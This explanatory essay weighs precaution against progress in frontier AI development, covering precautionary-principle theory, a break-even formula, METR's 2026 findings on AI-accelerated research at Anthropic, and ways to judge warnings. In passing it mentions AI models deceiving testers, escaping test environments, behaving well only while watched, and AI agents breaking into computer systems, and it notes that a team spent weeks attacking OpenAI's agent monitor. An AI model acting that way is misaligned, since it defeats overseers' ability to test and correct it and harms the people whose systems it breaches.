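# How to weigh precaution against progress in AI development without alarmism

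## What is being weighed and who decides

Precaution in AI development means accepting a drawback now, such as a later release or slower research, to reduce a harm that is possible but not established. The choice comes up whenever a developer trains or releases a frontier model, which is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Too much precaution deprives people of benefits, and too little exposes them to harms that may be irreversible. Decision-makers must choose before anyone knows how large the dangers are.

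Much of the worry concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers intend. Developers train a modern AI model on examples and feedback rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and then they test it. A model can pass the tests and still behave differently in a situation they did not cover. This is a nuisance in a weak model, but some researchers think that in a model much more capable than its overseers it poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others think this fear goes far beyond the evidence. The dispute has grown more urgent with the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, because faster development leaves people less time to find and fix faults.

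### Benefits forgone and harms avoided

Delaying AI progress delays its benefits to medicine, science and income. A treatment that arrives three years late doesn't help the patients who died in those years, and slower growth leaves people poorer than they could have been. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that automated AI research can make advanced intelligence cheaper for people everywhere, and that the same systems could work on alignment and help secure critical infrastructure. If that is right, a delay also means losing some safety work. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in the argument, though it adds that these benefits don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement.

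The risks to weigh against those benefits are misuse, loss of control and disruption. Misuse means that people use a capable system to do harm, for instance to break into computers or make a weapon. Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Disruption could come from ordinary, lawful use of systems that work as intended, if it puts people out of work faster than they can find new jobs.

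A precaution against one of these risks may do nothing about another. Keeping a model from the public makes misuse harder, but the company still runs the model on its own computers, where a loss of control could begin. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, made this point in January 2025 when it argued that testing models only before public release is not enough to manage their risks.

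### False alarms and missed dangers

A false alarm means restricting something that would have proved harmless, and a missed danger means allowing something that proves seriously harmful. The table shows these two errors and the two correct decisions, with an invented example of each.

| | The system would have done serious harm | The system would have proved harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrict** | Sound precaution: a company withholds a model that would have guided a novice through making a pathogen. | False alarm: a regulator keeps a diagnostic model out of hospitals for two years, and trials then show that it was safe all along. |
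| **Allow** | Missed danger: a company gives AI agents the run of its network, and they break into another firm's computers. | Sound permission: a company releases a coding assistant after ordinary tests, and programmers use it without incident. |

People are more likely to learn about a missed danger than a false alarm. When a company permanently withholds a model, nobody finds out what it would have done, so a false alarm can look like good judgment indefinitely. A missed danger tends to reach the newspapers and sometimes the legislature. In September 2026, for example, METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony about a hacking incident that involved AI agents, OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

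Given the same evidence, a stricter rule results in fewer missed dangers but more false alarms, and a looser rule does the opposite. Only better evidence reduces both errors. Until we have that evidence, principles about the burden of proof determine which error to risk.

### Alarmism and complacency

Alarmism is expressing more alarm, or demanding more drastic action, than the available evidence supports, and complacency is expressing more reassurance than it supports. Both are errors in handling evidence, so the outcome alone cannot show whether someone was alarmist or complacent. If a security team has good grounds for putting the chance of a serious breach at one in ten, its warning is justified even though there will probably be no breach. Someone who predicts certain disaster on a hunch is alarmist even if the disaster happens.

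A reassuring conclusion can also be correct but poorly supported. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but not Anthropic's argument for it, which relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

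### Who can delay, require or forbid

Companies can act fastest. They choose what to train, how long to test it and who may use it, and they can stop a project without asking anyone. Several have published safety policies that call for protective steps when a model reaches stated capabilities. Each policy binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can rewrite it. Companies also have to weigh the benefits of any delay against lost revenue and the risk that competitors may not wait.

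A legislature can forbid a use outright, require tests or incident reports, and set penalties that apply to every company in its territory. It can also compel disclosure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) backed the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows about the pace of its own research. But statutes usually take months or years to pass, and the leading developers release new models several times a year.

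Regulators have the powers that legislatures give them, which may include demanding information, writing detailed rules, fining a company or keeping a product off the market. In 2024, for example, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring developers to report on their most advanced models and computing clusters.

Outside evaluators such as METR cannot forbid anything. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. One of its employees and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR also gives technical help to the European AI Office. Its influence comes from what it publishes, which depends largely on what the companies let it see. Executives, scientists and other public figures have no formal say, but they put pressure on those who do, as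 with the open letters of 2023 and 2026.

### METR's findings of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which put numbers on what may be the early stages of recursive self-improvement, for years a subject of forecasts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time posts, spent eleven weeks inside the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

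The main public measure was an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

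METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so AI is still some way from improving itself unaided. But METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out.

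Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. The public evidence makes a fair case that progress has sped up, but outsiders have to rely largely on METR's word for the claim that AI is the main cause.

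The assessment also cast doubt on an earlier reassurance. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement may well have been true, but it was more reassuring than the figures behind it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of progress by AI.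 *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early November the company said in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads METR's findings as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed it.

A doubling may sound modest, but Cotra argues that it implies a much larger change in the work itself. The argument runs as follows. A model's capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to supply the whole speed-up, so they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour:

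pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Two to three times the pace then takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner at a higher pace, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. The match is only suggestive, because the equal weighting is an assumption and METR had warned in its own May review that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from staff about such things.

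METR's other November finding, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), is that AI models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would grow tenfold in a year. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure by timing people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks and running AI models on the same ones. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check.

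METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals. At the current pace, an error of that size amounts to a little over four months of progress. The scale is also uneven, as Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

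AI results are weaker on work that a computer cannot grade. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI figures showing that agents complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Succeeding about half the time on tasks of two to four hours is impressive, but it is well short of doing so on 27-hour tasks.

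Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from a capability index to METR's scale with OpenAI's and Google's internal records. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure for matching models and 41 times Google's. The extrapolations are not METR's own measurements, and Naam acknowledges that the index may be a poor measure and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Anthropic may also be far ahead of both companies, but outsiders can't test that until it publishes comparable figures.

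## Deciding who must prove what

The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. A system stays off the market if developers have to show that it is safe enough, but goes ahead if their critics have to show that it is too dangerous. The evidence about frontier models is usually inconclusive, and the companies hold most of it, as METR's November assessment illustrated. Whoever bears the burden will therefore often fail to meet it.

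"Burden of proof" can mean a duty to produce evidence or a duty to persuade, and the two can fall on different people. A law might make a company test its model and hand over the results, yet let it release the model unless a regulator finds a specific danger.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which lack of proof of harm is not a reason to put off protection. It took shape in West German environmental policy in the 1970s and now has more than twenty definitions. In the best-known weak version, the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, governments agreed not to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". This rule allows governments to act on incomplete evidence, but it does not specify who must prove what.

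In 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists went further at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They called for precaution whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They did not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, and they set no condition about cost. They also placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, "rather than the public". The full statement, which the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) published in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), requires an examination of all the alternatives, including doing nothing, but gives no rule for choosing among them.

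Some campaigners have asked for even more. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate subcommittee that the precautionary principle means preventing a risky activity until "scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". The economist Kaivanto points out in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025) that this is stricter than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which leaves a little room for error. No developer could meet this standard for a frontier model, because tests cover only some of the situations in which people will use it.

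The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out a more practical version of the principle. Before invoking it, officials must identify a potentially dangerous effect and get as complete a scientific evaluation as they can. Any measure must then be proportional to the level of protection they have chosen, and consistent with measures in similar areas where the science is complete. Officials must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as new data come in. A ban is sometimes the only adequate response, but a research project or a recommendation may be enough.

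The European Commission decides case by case who bears the burden of proof. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, except with medicines, pesticides and food additives. For other products, officials can require the maker to prove safety when they take a precautionary measure, but they can't require this of all makers as a general rule. Under that approach, a regulator could reasonably demand proof of safety for a model that can design pathogens but not for a spell checker.

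### Principles that favour innovation

The philosopher Max More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) reverses the Wingspread rule. More argues that freedom to innovate is so valuable that the burden of proof belongs to "those who propose restrictive measures". He also argues that decision-makers should count the opportunities a restriction would destroy, keep measures proportionate and set a time to revisit them. Most of this is consistent with the Commission's guidelines.

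The disagreement is over dangers for which there is little evidence. Max More puts known threats ahead of hypothetical ones and would consider a restriction only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity", so a remote chance of an enormous disaster would not justify one. But he also gives irreversible effects priority over temporary ones. An AI catastrophe is hypothetical and irreversible, and it is unclear which of these rules should take precedence.

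The policy analyst Adam Thierer has popularised a simpler rule, permissionless innovation. In a passage that Kaivanto quotes, Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will seriously harm society, and that any problems "can be addressed later". This suits most software, since a company can patch or withdraw a faulty product, but not technologies that could cause irreversible harm. People disagree about whether AI could cause such harm.

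The innovation principle holds that whenever EU institutions consider a regulation, its impact on innovation should be "fully assessed and addressed". An industry group, the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, has promoted it since 2013. The principle is ordinary good practice if "addressed" means that officials must take losses to innovation into account, but it amounts to a veto if they must prevent them all. Stockholm University Baltic Sea Centre's *Comment* (2018) warned that the innovation principle could weaken the precautionary principle, which has a basis in the EU treaties. At the time, the European Parliament was about to vote on Horizon Europe, a research programme and the first EU legislation to include the innovation principle.

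### Sunstein's objection to the strong form

The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak versions and most of the Commission's guidelines. Sunstein calls the weak versions a truism, though a useful one, because some people do demand certainty. In one poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem. Sunstein's objection is to the strong form, and it runs as follows:

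1. The strong form requires strict regulation of anything that might seriously harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive.
2. Strict regulation might itself cause serious harm. It can keep a beneficial product from people, push them towards a more dangerous substitute, or make them poorer and so less healthy.
3. Regulating lightly or not at all might also cause serious harm, which is why someone proposed strict regulation in the first place.
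4. The strong form therefore forbids every option and gives no guidance.

Advocates of precaution tend to overlook the second premise, which Sunstein supports with cases. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but delays good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. In 2001 US officials were considering lowering the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The lower limit might have saved anywhere from five to over a hundred lives a year, at an annual cost of more than $200 million. By one estimate, every $7.25 million spent on regulation leads to one death, so that spending would lead to nearly thirty deaths a year. Higher water bills might also have driven people to private wells containing even more arsenic. Sunstein does not vouch for these figures, but the strong form requires only that a harm be possible.

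AI precautions have similar side effects. A company that keeps a capable model from the public denies it to criminals, but also to people who would use it to find and fix flaws in critical software.

Even if the strong form gives no guidance, many people find its advice clear. Sunstein argues that this is because they look at one risk at a time. They feel losses more than forgone gains, notice vivid dangers more than familiar ones, and neglect the side effects of regulation. A regulator who thinks only about loss of control will conclude that precaution means stopping AI development, while one who thinks only about patients waiting for a cure will conclude that it means speeding up.

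The objection is convincing against a rule that ignores how likely and how large each harm is, but it does not show that all options are equally risky or that strict regulation of AI would be wrong.

### Attempts to rescue the strong form

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Steel examines several replies to this objection and finds most inadequate. Some defenders would ignore any risk that falls below a set level of evidence. But the side effects of a precaution may also meet that level, and then the principle again recommends both for and against the precaution. Others would consider only the danger at hand, so a surgeon prescribing antibiotics would think about infection but not about resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for disregarding a plausible and significant harm. The reply that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it is no better.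 Regulating is also an action, so any harm from a government's regulations would count for more than the harm it was trying to prevent.

Steel thinks the answer is a precise enough version of proportionality, which requires that the reasoning supporting a precaution not also rule it out. A regulator first decides how strong the evidence of a harm must be, and how bad the harm, to justify acting, and then judges the precaution's own harms by the same standards. Suppose the regulator will act on any scientifically plausible chance of many deaths, and proposes a ten-year halt to AI development. The halt might plausibly cause many deaths too, by delaying new medicines, so it fails by the regulator's own standards. A three-month delay for outside testing is much more likely to pass.

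This removes the incoherence by ruling out precautions that would defeat themselves. If the regulator acts only on threats of human extinction, delayed medicines no longer count against the ten-year halt, and the halt passes. But it fails again if it might let a less careful developer take the lead, since that could also end in extinction. People who set different standards, or who expect developers to react differently, will still reach different conclusions.

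### The worst-case rule and AI

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to narrow the principle to the cases where it works best. Gardiner starts from the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and limits it to certain conditions. In Steel's summary, these are that:

- nobody knows anything about the probabilities;
- the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe;
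- the precaution costs very little;
- every alternative might end in catastrophe.

The catastrophe must also be a realistic possibility. The philosopher Hopster notes that without a test like this, any imagined disaster would call for precautions.

AI only partly meets the first condition. Researchers can count incidents of AI-assisted hacking, but they have no track record to calculate the chance of human extinction from. The last condition is disputed, because people who expect current safety methods to keep working do not think that carrying on might end in catastrophe.

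Whether caution requires little sacrifice depends on the precaution. A few more weeks of testing, or a duty to report incidents, burdens a developer somewhat and the public very little. Stopping frontier development for years could deprive patients of treatments and leave many people poorer. The much greater harm of extinction may still be a good reason for a halt, but that is a different argument from the worst-case rule, because it requires some idea of how likely extinction is. The worst-case rule was supposed to work without one.

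The condition about cost also conflicts with the condition about certainty. Cheap measures guarantee nothing, since a developer can test a model for weeks and miss the fault, and a competitor may not test at all. An enforced worldwide halt might come closer to a guarantee but would be very expensive. Few if any AI precautions seem both nearly free and sure to prevent the worst outcome, so Gardiner's rule is little help with the main decisions about AI.

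Steel doubts that the rule adds much even where the conditions hold. Almost any sensible rule would favour a precaution that surely prevents a catastrophe and has hardly any downside, so the easy case doesn't help us decide the hard ones. Sunstein adds that regulators who plan for the worst case put too much effort into the least understood risks, when gathering information is sometimes far better. The philosopher Martin Peterson proved that precautionary rules conflict with other plausible requirements of rational choice. Defenders replied that the proofs do not apply when the probabilities are unknown, but *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends them to that case.

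### Why the weak forms are compatible

Kaivanto argues that the precautionary and innovation principles conflict only in their strong forms. The strong forms treat safety, or innovation, as something that no finite gain could outweigh, so people who hold opposite ones cannot compromise. The weak forms allow trade-offs. Without being certain, a regulator may restrict a system under weak precaution if the benefits of restriction outweigh its harms, or permit it under the weak innovation principle if the system's benefits justify the risk. Both principles require the regulator to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed danger, so they lead to the same decision when the estimates are the same.

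On this view, people need a precautionary principle partly because of a scientific convention. In many fields, researchers report an effect only if results at least as striking as theirs would turn up by chance less than 5% of the time. This fixes the rate of false alarms, however harmful it would be to miss a real danger. Kaivanto describes the principle as a patch for the mismatch between this convention and what policymakers need. Regulators who weighed consequences and probabilities directly would not need the principle.

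Kaivanto weighs precaution against progress using signal detection theory, a statistical method for telling real signals from noise. Its simplest form needs only three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that a system would do serious harm. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to restrict a harmless system than to allow it. Let *M* be the loss from a missed danger, meaning how much worse it is to allow a harmful system than to restrict it.

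Restricting is a mistake only if the system is harmless, so the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Allowing is a mistake only if the system is harmful, so the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Restricting is therefore the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *p* × (*F* + *M*) > *F*, so the threshold is

*p*\* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

This is the break-even probability, at which restricting and allowing have the same expected loss. Suppose a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so that *F* = 1 and *M* = 99. The threshold is then 1/100, and the regulator should restrict when the probability of harm is above 1%. At 2%, for example, restricting has an expected loss of 0.98, compared with 1.98 for allowing.

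Now suppose the precaution is much more expensive, with *F* = 30 and *M* still 99. The threshold rises to 30/129, or about 23%. At a probability of 2%, restricting now has an expected cost of 29.4 against 1.98 for allowing, so the regulator should allow the system. Only the precaution has changed between the two cases. As Kaivanto stresses, nobody can say whether a risk justifies precaution without specifying the precaution.

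The threshold also clarifies the burden of proof. At a threshold of 1%, a developer in effect has to show that its system is at least 99% likely to be harmless. At 23%, critics have to make a substantial case, though they need not show that harm is more likely than not. Blackwelder's standard corresponds to a threshold of zero, which makes sense only if a false alarm does no harm or a missed danger is infinitely bad. If human extinction is infinitely bad, however, then so is even a tiny chance that the precaution itself leads to extinction, and Sunstein's objection applies again.

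Kaivanto expresses the same rule as a test of new evidence. The evidence has to be more likely to come from a harmful system than from a harmless one by at least this ratio:

required ratio = (1 − *p*₀) / *p*₀ × *F* / *M*

Here *p*₀ is the probability of harm before the evidence. If the regulator starts at 0.1%, the cheap precaution requires evidence about ten times as likely to come from a harmful system as from a harmless one, and the expensive precaution requires evidence about 300 times as likely.

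In Kaivanto's model, waiting and monitoring is the better policy when tests can tell harmful systems from harmless ones and neither error, allowing a harmful system or restricting a harmless one, has a vastly greater expected loss. Regulators can often maintain these conditions by using a sandbox, a supervised trial of limited length and scale, because a small trial limits the damage if the system turns out to be harmful. The EU AI Act provides for sandboxes. When people do not trust the tests, they rely on their prior views of how likely harm is and how bad each error would be. Even a small difference in those views can then lead one group to demand an end to all restrictions and another to demand a shutdown.

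### What the threshold leaves out

The formula gives a clear answer only if *p* has a known value. If informed estimates run from 0.1% to 20%, they fall on both sides of a 1% threshold, so the formula can't settle whether to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that philosophers discuss these principles as rules for choosing under uncertainty or ignorance, where standard decision theory fits less well. The formula still shows which disagreements matter. Two experts who put the risk at 3% and 20% should both support the cheap precaution and oppose the expensive one.

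*F* and *M* are sums over everyone, so they don't show who gains and who loses. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) observe in *Knowing and acting* that the amount of knowledge people require before acting is likely to depend on their position. In their example of fossil fuels, the companies collect the profits without bearing the full burden of the pollution. AI developers similarly earn the revenue from an early release while others bear much of the risk. Kaivanto accepts that interest groups will fight over all of these figures.

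*M* should also include only the harm that the precaution would prevent, rather than the whole harm of the catastrophe. If a precaution would prevent only a third of the harm, *M* falls from 99 to 33 and the threshold rises from 1% to about 3%. Any new danger that the precaution creates raises the threshold further, because it makes restricting worse whether or not the system is harmful.

The formula is based on expected losses and makes no allowance for people's dislike of large losses. Sunstein gives the example of a choice between a certain loss of $20 and a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble's expected loss is $19.80, so it is slightly better under the formula, but most people would rather lose the $20. A society that feels the same way about catastrophes should act at a somewhat lower probability than the one calculated with the formula.

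A single comparison also ignores what regulators could learn by waiting. If they allow something irreversible, they lose the chance to decide later with better evidence, and Kaivanto would count the value of that chance as part of the harm from missing a danger. But people also learn by acting, as More points out, so a regulator who stops an experiment loses what it would have revealed. Which loss is larger depends on whether researchers can study the danger safely on a small scale.

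Frontier models pose the hardest problem for this method. A regulator can make a fair attempt at estimating *F* and *M* for a model that reads chest scans in one hospital, but a general-purpose model has an open-ended range of uses, some of them criminal, and can spread easily across borders. Nobody can list everything that could be lost by restricting or allowing it, so Kaivanto concludes that the method can justify sandboxes for particular applications of such models but not for the models themselves.

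## Testing whether a warning is alarmist or justified

The break-even formula requires a probability of harm, and most people have to rely on someone else's estimate. They hear an engineer predict disaster or an executive promise that all is well, and they can't test either claim themselves. They need a way to judge such claims before they use the formula.

A warning's tone is a poor guide to whether it is justified, since a calm report can overstate a danger and a frightened engineer can be right. It is more useful to ask people who warn and people who reassure the same six questions about their evidence.

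| | Asked of a warning | Asked of a reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal path** | By what steps would the harm come about? | What exactly would prevent it? |
| **Early steps** | Has anyone observed the first of those steps? | Has anyone seen the safeguard work in realistic conditions? |
| **Probability and date** | How likely is the harm, and by when? | How unlikely is it, and for how long? |
| **Change of mind** | What finding would make the speaker less worried? | What finding would make the speaker more worried? |
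| **Severity** | Does the evidence point to harm as bad as the speaker claims, or only to some harm? | Does the evidence rule out the worst harm, or only lesser ones? |
| **Response** | Is the evidence strong enough for the proposed action? | Is the evidence strong enough to justify doing so little? |

A warning can do badly on one question and still be right, and any of the questions can mislead, so the answers can't be added up into a score.

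### Causal path and early steps

When a warning explains how the danger would come about, other people can check each step. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives such an explanation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if researchers build it with today's methods. It argues that AI will not stop improving at the human level, that systems far beyond that level will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that building such a system would be lethal. A critic can accept the first claim and reject the third. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes a protest poster that reads "AI WILL KILL US ALL". The poster doesn't explain how this would happen, so a critic has no steps to check.

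A vivid story can be mistaken for a plausible account of how a catastrophe would happen. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, an AI infects the world's cities with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Each detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely, because all the details have to come true together. Dismissing a danger because nobody can fill in the details is also a mistake. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat them. But the comparison applies only if the AI is that much more capable than people and is working against them, which the two sides dispute.

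In most accounts of how people might lose control of AI, models first deceive their testers or slip out of a test environment. Once somebody has observed these early steps, the argument no longer depends on theory alone. But the same misbehaviour could also occur in a world where AI stays manageable. As in Kaivanto's test of new evidence, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the observation is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

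A lack of warning signs is harder to interpret. Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that researchers cannot ethically "test to failure" when the failure might be a catastrophe for civilisation. Someone who fears that an AI will behave well until it is strong enough to win does not expect a small takeover first, so the lack of one should not reassure them. They should still expect minor deceptions by weaker models, or other early signs. If a theory implies no visible signs at any stage, nobody can confirm it in time, and the case for precaution depends entirely on how sound the theory is.

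### Numbers, dates and changes of mind

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Readers can compare that figure with a break-even probability or with other people's estimates, which they can't do with "AI could kill us all" because "could" covers both one chance in two and one in a billion.

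Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that Hubinger's figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. This is a fair warning against false precision, but any probability of human extinction has to be a judgment, because nobody can measure how often a one-off event happens. Such a judgment deserves some trust, though less than a measured rate.

Figures also change as people repeat them. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later gives the date as 2030. Wennerberg also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw "maybe 20%" odds that within a year AI misalignment would stop people from living normally. Shlegeris was including death, enslavement and collateral damage such as a major war, so it would be wrong to repeat this as a 20% chance of extinction. A year without any of these harms would not refute his estimate either,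 because it implies about an 80% chance of such a year.

Asking what would change a speaker's mind helps to separate a forecast from a fixed conviction. AI makes this difficult, because a model might behave well only while people are testing it. Navaie notes that an apparent pass "may itself be evidence" of deception. That can be true of a suspiciously perfect result, but there is a limit, which follows from the rules of probability:

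P(danger) = P(pass) × P(danger | pass) + P(fail) × P(danger | fail)

A person who becomes more alarmed whatever a test shows is not learning from it. The estimate of danger before a test is the average of the estimates after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is, so they cannot both be higher. Suppose someone puts the danger at 10%, gives the model a 20% chance of failing, and would raise the estimate to 30% if it failed. If the model passes, the estimate has to fall to 5%.

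However, a dogmatic speaker can still be right. And a speaker can appear open-minded by naming a finding that nobody could ever produce.

### Severity and response

A common way to exaggerate is to present evidence of one harm as evidence of a much larger one. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argues that an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal is evidence of a mundane security danger, not of approaching doom. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI is already doing harm but rejects the idea that it might wipe people out within five years.

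Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks risk down in a way that helps here:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the probability of the dangerous event, the exposure is the value of what it could destroy, and the vulnerability is how much of that value would be lost if it happened. In an extinction warning, the exposure is as large as possible, since it covers everyone alive and all later generations, but this doesn't establish how large the hazard or the vulnerability is. Benthall complains that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard and asks what outcome could be "similarly bad" to extinction. Whoever gives the warning has to name one, such as a permanent dictatorship.

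The severity question is unfair when people use it to demand direct evidence of extinction, which would come too late to be useful. The question also applies more strongly to reassurances than to warnings. Navaie argues that the worse and less reversible a failure would be, the stronger the evidence must be that it won't happen. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't propose such a figure for AI, which has no comparable record to calculate one from, but does find that the evidence is thin. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main result. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

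Even a sound warning can come with a disproportionate remedy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, has argued that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre and to accept some risk of nuclear war. Such a policy requires far stronger evidence than a duty to report incidents would, because it could kill millions. People also make the mistake of rejecting a warning because they dislike the proposed remedy. It is safer to judge the danger first and the remedy separately.

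### Three past warnings

The introduction to a book chapter by Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, lists Frankenstein, the "population bomb" and the Year 2000 bug among centuries of doom stories. The warnings about population and the Year 2000 bug were of very different quality, and the warning about ozone depletion, which is not on the list, differed from both.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The forecast gave a date and a cause, population outgrowing the food supply, and there were early signs, since India had just had two terrible harvests. But famines in that decade killed a few million people, not hundreds of millions. Farmers were already planting new high-yield wheat and rice, and harvests rose faster than the population. The forecast can't be defended by saying that prevention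 worked, because Ehrlich had said the famines would come whatever emergency programmes anyone started. He also supported drastic remedies, such as cutting off food aid to countries that seemed beyond saving, and compulsory birth control if voluntary methods failed. There was good evidence of a serious food problem, but not of one so large and unavoidable.

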